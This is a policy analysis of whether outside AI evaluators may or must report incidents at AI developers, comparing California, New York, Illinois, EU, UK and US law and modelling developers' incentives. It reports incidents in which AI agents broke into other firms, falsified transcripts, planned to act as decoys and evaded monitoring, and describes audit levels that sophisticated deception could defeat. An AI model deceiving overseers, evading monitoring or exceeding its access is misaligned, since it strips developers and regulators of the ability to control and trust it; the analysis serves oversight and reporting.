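The British institute had several advantages in July that it would lack if it learned of an incident inside a developer. It had the complete logs, so it could establish what had happened without requesting records. It could name the models without revealing a secret, because OpenAI had already released Sol and Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5. The attack had also left traces on a public website, where a student had already challenged it, so keeping quiet would have been risky. The case is good evidence that the institute is willing to report its own failures, but it does not show whether the institute's agreements would let it report something a developer had told it in confidence.

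Irregular's position is closer to that of an evaluator keeping a developer's information confidential. The incidents took place in an environment Irregular had built, yet it let its customers speak first and would not say how many there were. A company this cautious about its own tests is unlikely to go public with an incident it hears about while working for a customer.

METR does not have customers in that sense, but it also treats such knowledge as secret. It puts information about developers' "internal incidents" in its most sensitive class of data, alongside their training methods and release dates, and guards it more closely than the output of an unreleased model. This classification protects the information from theft and does not by itself forbid METR from reporting an incident with permission.

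New contract terms could make reporting easier or harder. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". If these processes only require an evaluator to alert OpenAI quickly, they will help contain the next incident. If they also require the evaluator to wait for OpenAI's approval before telling anyone else, a test like the one in July could take much longer than a week to become public.

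## What the law lets or requires an evaluator to report

California, Illinois, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents. None of these laws requires an outside evaluator to report an incident it learns about at a developer. Britain and the US federal government impose no general duty to report AI incidents.

An evaluator that wants to report an incident needs to know whether its contract and the law allow it to, and whether the law protects it afterwards. The answers can differ. In California, for example, anyone can report an incident to the state, but a developer may still be able to sue an evaluator for doing so.

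### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

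The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

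The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the incidents of 2026 fell far short of that threshold. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did a billion dollars of damage. It might still count as deception of the developer, because the agents falsified transcripts and, as the Office of Sen. Blumenthal noted, some had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. But OpenAI could answer that none of this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

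An evaluator may use the same reporting route as a developer, because the state must open it to any "member of the public". A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An evaluator that had read the company's records could supply all of this. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. It can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

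The reporting section does not override confidentiality agreements. The law's whistleblower section does, but only for a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

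The definition fairly describes a METR researcher's job and does not specify an employer. A researcher could therefore argue that the law covers them and that a developer's NDA can't stop them from going to the attorney general. A court would probably disagree, because legislators removed outsiders from the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as all employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles.

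The argument is stronger for an evaluator who works inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two businesses responsible as joint employers. The law firm advises developers to check that their contractors follow the whistleblower rules too. Someone who spends months in a developer's offices, using its equipment, looks more like its employee than someone who tests a model over an API. No court appears to have ruled on this.

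Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that the developers' worries about trade secrets were serious. This concern is reasonable for a company's thousands of staff and contractors, but much weaker for outside evaluators. There are few of them, the developer has chosen to trust them with its secrets, and they would be reporting to an official in confidence. The expert panel that advised the governor in June 2025 had recommended protecting third parties.

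The law protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An employee who reports a smaller danger needs to show a suspected violation of the law. The newspaper somewhat overstates how little the law protects, because its comparison with other industries suggests that employees have no protection before harm occurs.

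California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 confirms that the statute still applies to people who are not covered employees. If METR punished a researcher for reporting a developer's violation, the researcher could probably rely on section 1102.5. But the statute mainly restrains a person's own employer, so it would not stop the developer from suing METR or ending its access.

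SB 53 also requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It does not have to name the evaluators, publish their findings or describe their contracts. Giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as releasing it, so the developer doesn't have to publish this summary for a model that only it and its testers use. Instead, it sends the state confidential summaries of its own assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

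SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the American center's unpublished testing agreements count as contracts and forbid a disclosure, they might override the state's reporting rule.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law and put the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining private companies than an emergency office does.

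New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in its deadline. A developer must disclose an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, members of the public will be able to report incidents, and the form will ask whether an incident involved internal use (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what the form must contain). An evaluator will therefore be able to report an incident but will not have to.

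New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection and requires no outside audits, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had both. Whistleblowers will have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers individual independent contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law was broken, but the danger must come from an activity of the person's own employer. A contractor hired directly by a developer could therefore use section 740 to report that developer, while a METR employee probably could not, because their employer is METR.

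Both states' laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Required audits in Illinois and registered auditors in California

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under a law Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that fails to arrange the audit, or fails to report a critical safety incident, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

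The auditor has far better access than METR can insist on today. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

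The auditor has no duty to tell the state anything. It gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may also require the auditor to keep information confidential and forbid it to take notes or remove documents. An auditor that found an unreported incident could include it in the report, but the developer would redact the report before any official read it. The developer would have to describe and justify its redactions, so officials would at least know that something was missing.

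The audit might not cover incident reporting directly. Under the engrossed text, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a separate section. A developer must follow its own framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore treat a hidden incident as a deviation from the framework, though a cautious auditor might decide it was outside the audit's scope.

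Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee as California. California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents all three as Illinois's improvements on California's approach.

California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing.

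From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer's monitoring matched its published framework might count, since SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, but a test of what a model can do probably would not. METR and Apollo may therefore have to register for some of their work.

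*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to give the company it audited a report describing any deficiencies and any material gaps in the evidence. The auditor must keep its documentation for ten years, which would help a later investigation, but does not have to send any of it to the state. A 2025 draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have let auditors disclose confidential information only in listed circumstances. The final law dropped that clause, so it doesn't forbid auditors from reporting an incident, but it also doesn't protect them from a breach-of-contract claim if they do.

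AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff if they report that the auditor has broken the registry's rules. Such a report could indirectly reveal an incident at a developer. Suppose an audit team found a break-in within the scope of its work, and a manager removed it from the audit report to please the client. A junior auditor could tell the attorney general that the manager had failed to report honestly, and would have to mention the break-in to explain the complaint. If the audit report included the break-in and the developer ignored it, this law would not protect the junior auditor for disclosing it.

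According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of large developers and sent the results to the attorney general. The legislature removed this before passing the bill.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. The Act's threshold for a serious incident is much lower than California's. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights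 law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report:

| What the incident involved | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
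| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use may also be exempt. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could have argued that the act did not cover most of what happened. It would still have had to consider the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

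Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access for further research, including to versions with few safeguards. They promise not to take legal action against those who act responsibly, and not to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. This is the clearest limit in any of these jurisdictions on a developer's veto over publication. But these promises cover research on models already on the market, and do not extend to an evaluator who reads internal records under an NDA.

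Evaluators do not have to report incidents to the AI Office. But under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or run its own evaluation of the model.

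The qualified alert is the nearest thing in current law to an official channel from outside experts to a regulator, but only the panel can send one. Its members must be independent of AI providers, which might exclude staff of an organisation that developers pay. An evaluator could give the panel information, but the act does not release the evaluator from its NDA. An alert is about a model's risk, so a past incident would be relevant mainly as evidence that the risk continues. METR has a contract to assist the AI Office, but that does not entitle it to pass on what developers have told it in confidence.

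The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects individual evaluators better than any American law described here. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including anyone working under the direction of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The breach can be at another organisation that the person deals with through their job, as it would be for an evaluator. A person who has reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and that reporting it is necessary to reveal the breach, is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. They can go directly to an authority, and since November 2025 the AI Office has run an anonymous channel for this purpose. Going to the press is riskier, because they must normally have reported to an authority first and received no response, unless the danger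 is imminent or an official report would be pointless.

Two limits reduce the directive's value to the main evaluators. It covers only reports of a breach or of conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and an incident during research on an unreleased model may be neither. It also takes effect through national laws, and a METR researcher in California who has never worked in Europe may be unable to rely on any of them.

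### Britain

Britain has no statute requiring developers to report AI incidents, so an evaluator there cannot cite a breach of one. But British whistleblower law is broad in some ways. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker's disclosure can qualify for protection if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law. The legal obligation can arise under foreign law, so an Apollo employee in London could in principle make a protected disclosure about a developer's failure to report an incident to California.

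Section 43J of the act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. A ban on such disclosures in Apollo's employment contract would therefore have no effect. But the NDA between Apollo and OpenAI is an agreement between two companies, so section 43J doesn't apply to it. OpenAI could still hold Apollo to the NDA, even though the act would stop Apollo from dismissing the employee.

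An evaluator working inside a developer's British office might have a better case. The act's definition of "worker" includes some people whom one organisation supplies to work for another, and the host company may then count as an employer too. This rule was designed for arrangements such as agency work, and a tribunal would have to decide whether the evaluator worked for the developer or only on its premises.

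The law also makes it easier to report to some people than to others. A worker can tell their own employer, or the company responsible for the problem, with few further conditions. They can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator that the government lists for a particular subject. No AI body appears to be on that list, and the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The Information Commissioner is listed for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for safety at work, but an AI agent that evades its developer's monitoring may fall outside both subjects. MPs are also on the list, but only for subjects already assigned to another body on it.

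If there is no suitable prescribed person, a worker who discloses more widely, for instance to the institute or a newspaper, must meet stricter conditions. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the tribunal must consider whether it broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else. An evaluator's NDA with a developer would therefore count against the evaluator's employee, even though the employee never signed it. The conditions are looser if the problem is exceptionally serious.

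The same act covers civil servants at the institute, but it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as one could be under the Official Secrets Act. Under the Civil Service Code, officials should also report evidence of criminal or unlawful activity to the police or an appropriate regulator. This is the closest thing to a duty to report that staff at any of the main evaluators have, but it is a rule of their employment, not of AI law, and it does not cover incidents that broke no law.

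### US federal law

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection applies regardless of who employs the individual. The violation need only be suspected, which helps an evaluator who can't tell whether a developer was legally required to report an incident.

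The protection doesn't cover much of what an evaluator would report about an incident, because the information is confidential but not a trade secret. A developer could still sue for breach of the NDA. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but a researcher can't count on that if the incident may not be a crime. Blumenthal's office wrote that OpenAI's agents had broken into other firms, "which could be considered a federal crime". It did not say who would have committed the crime, and computer-crime law generally requires a person to have acted intentionally.

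A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives stronger protection against restrictive contracts. It forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator could rely on it if a developer had misled investors about an incident, but not if the developer had said nothing and had no duty to disclose it.

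Federal whistleblower law gives officials at the American center a different route. It protects an employee who tells an agency's inspector general, or the independent Office of Special Counsel, about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection applies even if a statute forbids the employee to tell the public. The law also protects disclosures of unclassified information to Congress. But it exists mainly to expose wrongdoing in government, so an official who reported a private company's conduct might have to show that the government's own interests were involved.

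Several bills would strengthen evaluators' position, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in January will lapse.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do the most for individuals. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law in AI development, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The second would cover some incidents that break no law. The bill would prevent people from signing these rights away. Because it focuses on retaliation by an employer, a METR employee would still have a weaker claim against a developer than the developer's own contractor.

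In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American center would license auditors, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The center would receive the results and could refer matters to the US attorney general. Of the laws and proposals covered here, this one would create the most direct route from an outside evaluator to an authority that can act, though it would still depend on the auditor treating an incident as relevant to the audit.

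In July, days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control. As Reuters describes them, neither proposal would require an auditor to report an incident.

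Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing advanced models, so federal testers would no longer need a company's consent. A year later, Blumenthal was still citing the bill as a fix for the problem.

Anthropic proposed a simpler change in a policy framework it released in June 2026. The law would require developers to engage independent evaluators, who would have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Evaluators could not disclose confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters or a model's design or cost, but they could generally publish anything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. A developer could still argue that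 an incident was confidential, or that the details of a break-in were a matter of national security.

### Three people who learn of the same incident

Suppose a developer's agents got onto the internet during training and spent a week leaving each other messages on an abandoned website. They hurt nobody and stole nothing. The developer cut off their access, decided that no law required a report, and told only its outside evaluators, in confidence. A METR employee in California, an Apollo employee in London and a civil servant at the UK institute each hear about it and think a regulator should know.

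All three can urge the developer to report the incident. The table shows what else each could do, assuming their organisation's agreement with the developer makes no exception for incidents.

| Person | Must they report it? | May they report it? | Does the law protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR employee | No | California's public reporting route is open to them, but the incident may not qualify, and the NDA probably forbids it. | Only partly, and only if they reasonably suspect a violation, such as a failure to report. State law then protects them from retaliation by METR, and federal law protects a confidential report to an official from trade-secret claims. The developer could still sue for breach of contract. |
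| Apollo employee | No | They can tell Apollo's managers. No British regulator is listed for AI incidents, and the NDA probably forbids Apollo to tell anyone else. | Only if they reasonably believe that the incident shows a danger to someone's health or safety, or a breach of a legal duty, including a foreign one. They are then protected from Apollo, but not clearly from the developer. |
| Civil servant | No, unless they find evidence of unlawful activity | They can tell their managers, and can give the information to an intelligence service for use in its work. Telling the press would break the Civil Service Code. | The duty of confidence does not prevent a report to an intelligence service. For other disclosures, they face the same test as the Apollo employee and lose protection if the disclosure is a crime. |

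## Whether a duty to report would work

Current law does not require outside evaluators to tell an authority about incidents they find at a developer. An obvious reform would be to require it, but this would do little good if evaluators rarely find incidents, and it could do harm if developers responded by keeping evaluators out. There is some experience to draw on, because accountants and air-accident investigators have worked under similar rules for decades.

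### What share of incidents would get out

An evaluator can bring an incident to light only if the incident is within the scope of its work and happened in a period it can examine. The evaluator then has to notice the incident and be free to report it. The chance that an incident gets out this way is the product of four probabilities:

chance it gets out = chance it is in scope × chance it falls in the access period × chance the evaluator notices it × chance the evaluator may tell anyone

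Each probability after the first applies only to incidents that have passed the earlier steps. The third, for example, is the chance that the evaluator notices an incident that is in scope and happens during the access period. That chance is higher than it would be for incidents at the company in general.

In an invented example, half of a developer's incidents are in scope, 30% of those fall in the access period, the evaluator notices 60% of what remains, and it may report half of what it notices. The evaluator could then report only 4.5% of the developer's incidents (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.045), even though none of the four numbers looks alarming by itself.

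Nobody knows the real values. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the topics, the dates, the transcripts and what METR could publish, which shows how each value can fall.

A duty to report changes only the last number. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 in the invented case doubles the result to 9%, so 91% of incidents still stay inside the company. Extending the access period to cover every incident in scope would do more, raising the result to 15% without a duty. Both reforms together would raise it to 30%. The access period depends on which records an evaluator may search, so an evaluator who works for six days can cover a year by searching a year of logs. Letting evaluators search old logs may be one of the easier improvements to make.

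Even a channel that catches 4.5% of incidents can reveal that a company has a problem. If a developer had 20 incidents in a year and each had an independent 4.5% chance of being reported, the chance that at least one was reported would be about 60%. The real chance would probably be lower, because a contract that bars an evaluator from reporting one incident will usually bar reporting the others too. But a regulator that heard of one incident could ask the company about the rest.

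### Estimating the incidents on nobody's list

A regulator that received incident lists from both a developer and its evaluators could use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents neither had found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked.

Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, evaluators find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The company has therefore reported 10 of the 15 incidents that evaluators found, or two-thirds. If it is equally good at catching the incidents that evaluators missed, its 40 are two-thirds of the total:

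estimated total = 40 × 15 / 10 = 60

The two lists contain 45 different incidents, after removing 10 duplicate entries. An estimated 15 more incidents are on neither list. This estimate is rough because the counts are small, and a standard approximation puts the total number of incidents between 45 and about 75.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. A company that chooses what evaluators see can easily break this assumption. Suppose it mostly gives them files about incidents it has already reported. They again find 15 incidents, but this time 14 are on the company's list. The estimated total drops to about 43. The two lists now contain 41 different incidents, so only about two seem to be missing, and the company looks almost completely open. In the extreme case, evaluators learn of incidents only from the company, which shows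 them only those on its list, so the estimate always equals the company's own count.

A company could also bias the estimate upwards by steering evaluators away from incidents it had already reported, but it has little reason to make itself look worse. The estimate is likely to be too low even if the company is honest, because the company and the evaluators will both tend to find conspicuous incidents, such as an agent taking down a server, and miss subtle ones, such as an agent quietly falsifying a result. A regulator should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

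Evaluators can reduce the bias by drawing their own random sample from the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends random sampling and systematic comparisons of a company's public and private documents to guard against selective disclosure. METR's random checks of the agents' messages at OpenAI worked because METR had the complete message board.

The calculation also needs lists that identify each incident. METR has not published such lists for the 44 incidents in its four-company pilot, so outsiders cannot use those incidents for an estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments build systems through which companies would confidentially report several measures, including the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight. It suggests that these reports could take the form of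 industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but a regulator could not use them to tell whether two lists include the same incident. For that, it would need at least a date and a short description of each incident.

### What a developer risks by letting evaluators in

A simple model shows why a duty to report could backfire. Let *B* be the value to a developer of giving an evaluator access. It includes expert testing, credibility with customers and goodwill from governments. Let *q* be the chance that the evaluator finds something reportable, *r* the chance that it reports what it finds, and *C* the cost of a report to the developer. The expected cost of access is then *qrC*, and a developer with a free choice will keep giving access as long as

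*B* > *qrC*

Suppose access is worth 10 to the developer, the chance of a reportable find in each review is 0.2, and a report would do the developer 100 in harm on the same scale. If the evaluator reports a share *r* of what it finds, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 × *r*, or 20*r*, which exceeds 10 once *r* exceeds 0.5. An evaluator that reports just under half of what it finds can stay, and about one review in ten will produce a report. A duty to report everything raises the expected harm to 20, twice what access is worth, so the developer ends the arrangement and there are no reports.

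Developers would respond differently depending on how many incidents they had. If a developer had few, *q* might be 0.05, so its expected cost under a full duty would be only 5 and it would let the evaluator stay. Developers with the most to report would withdraw from evaluation.

A developer could also stay and show the evaluator less. In the earlier coverage example, a duty raised the chance of being free to report from 0.5 to 1. If the developer responded by halving the scope, from 0.5 to 0.25, the share of incidents reported would be 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 1, or 4.5%, the same as before the duty. The law would appear to have worked, since evaluators would be reporting everything they found.

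Giving evaluators access creates security risks even if nobody reports anything. The risks that Hurel and colleagues rated reduce *B*, and with it the amount of reporting a developer will tolerate. Developers would therefore tolerate more incident reporting if evaluations were more secure.

METR's worry about future invitations influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. This is direct evidence that evaluators take the problem into account. METR wrote that it was "consciously aware that we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. It also wanted to avoid discouraging companies from volunteering information about misaligned models.

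In the model's terms, METR was trying to keep *rC* low. It could do this by softening its wording, which lowers the cost of a report, or by leaving something out, which lowers the chance that readers learn of it. There is no sign that METR left out a serious incident, but readers cannot tell which decisions it would have made differently if it had been sure of being invited back. METR charged OpenAI no fee, so banning developers from paying evaluators would not have removed the pressure.

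The model is too pessimistic in one respect. *C* should include only the extra damage done by an evaluator's report, because an incident may become public without one, and a developer that concealed it may then suffer more. Meta's breach during testing became public through a leak, and strangers found the agents' posts on the German website. A developer that expects its incidents to become public anyway has less reason to fear evaluators and may even want one to confirm that it handled an incident well.

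### What compulsory access would and would not fix

If the law required developers to admit evaluators, a developer could no longer respond to a strict evaluator by going without one. Evaluators would have less reason to soften their reports, and the developers with the most incidents could not opt out. Brundage and colleagues also argue that market pressure alone may not influence every developer, because some have few business customers to reassure or release no products.

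According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly divided over the proposal (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules*, 2026).

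Compulsory access would still leave evaluators under pressure to be lenient if each developer could choose its own evaluator, because a strict one would lose the work to a more relaxed one. Accounting has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting for the same client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead, but do not yet recommend a particular option. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use for cyber assessments would avoid the problem, since they do not rely on developers' money.

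Nor does a legal right of entry help an evaluator notice an incident that the company has hidden. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it would still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks' work, with the company's statements taken largely at face value | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
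| 2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

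In January 2026 they described level 1 as the highest level reached in practice, and thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's later work at OpenAI and Anthropic involved deeper access than a typical level 1 audit, but it was far from continuous monitoring over years. A law passed now would therefore mostly require audits in which a determined company could deceive the auditors.

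The sums in the table are small for a frontier developer, but finding enough qualified people would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI employ only a few hundred of them. They warn that requiring more audits than the field can do well would encourage auditors to cut corners.

Evaluating a company under a legal order, with a duty to report what is learned, could also make its staff less helpful. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming in August, when the company had invited it in. Had METR come under such an order, they might have answered only the exact questions asked or put less in writing.

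A legal role would also expose evaluators to more political attacks. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and takes a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Developers can now turn away evaluators they distrust, so such objections would carry more weight if the law forced developers to admit evaluators from a short approved list. Open rules for joining the list would answer some of these objections.

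### American auditors and Section 10A

American company auditors have had a duty to report since 1996. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor who learns of a possible illegal act at a client to inform management and make sure the board knows. The auditor must also report its conclusions to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not dealt with it properly, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.

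The board has one business day to inform the SEC, the US securities regulator, and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. These reports are not public, and the statute protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in them.

Auditors rarely reach the reporting stage. The SEC had received six reports by 14 December 1999, according to *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), a study by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The SEC had identified seven other cases in which a report might have been due, but concluded that four of them showed no sign of an illegal act that required one. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted another 23 reports by 15 May 2003, for a total of 29 in more than seven years. By then the SEC had brought actions against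 eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, in some cases because the company had corrected the problem.

For comparison, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in a single year, and about 23%, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Auditors may not have noticed an illegal act in every one of those cases, but the gap is so large that Section 10A can only have been a minor source of the SEC's knowledge about accounting problems.

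The accounting profession gave GAO a more favourable explanation, which is that boards usually fix a problem once an auditor raises it. This is plausible, and it would mean that the threat of a report was usually enough. But some auditors failed to make reports they should have made. By May 2003 the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for this. Six had been settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

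The comparison between auditors and AI evaluators fails in several ways. A listed company must have an auditor, so it cannot avoid Section 10A by declining to hire one. The duty covers illegal acts that affect the accounts, whereas an AI agent's misbehaviour may break no law and cost the company nothing. Auditors have established methods for checking whether a company's books are complete, but nobody has equivalent methods for AI agents' logs. Even with these advantages, auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues. An AI evaluator under a similar duty would probably report an even smaller share of what went wrong.

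### British auditors and financial regulators

Under Britain's Banking Act 1987, a bank's auditor could tell the Bank of England about a problem at the bank without breaching confidentiality, but did not have to. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had committed fraud on a huge scale. Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry into its supervision recommended making reporting a duty, and the government did so in 1994.

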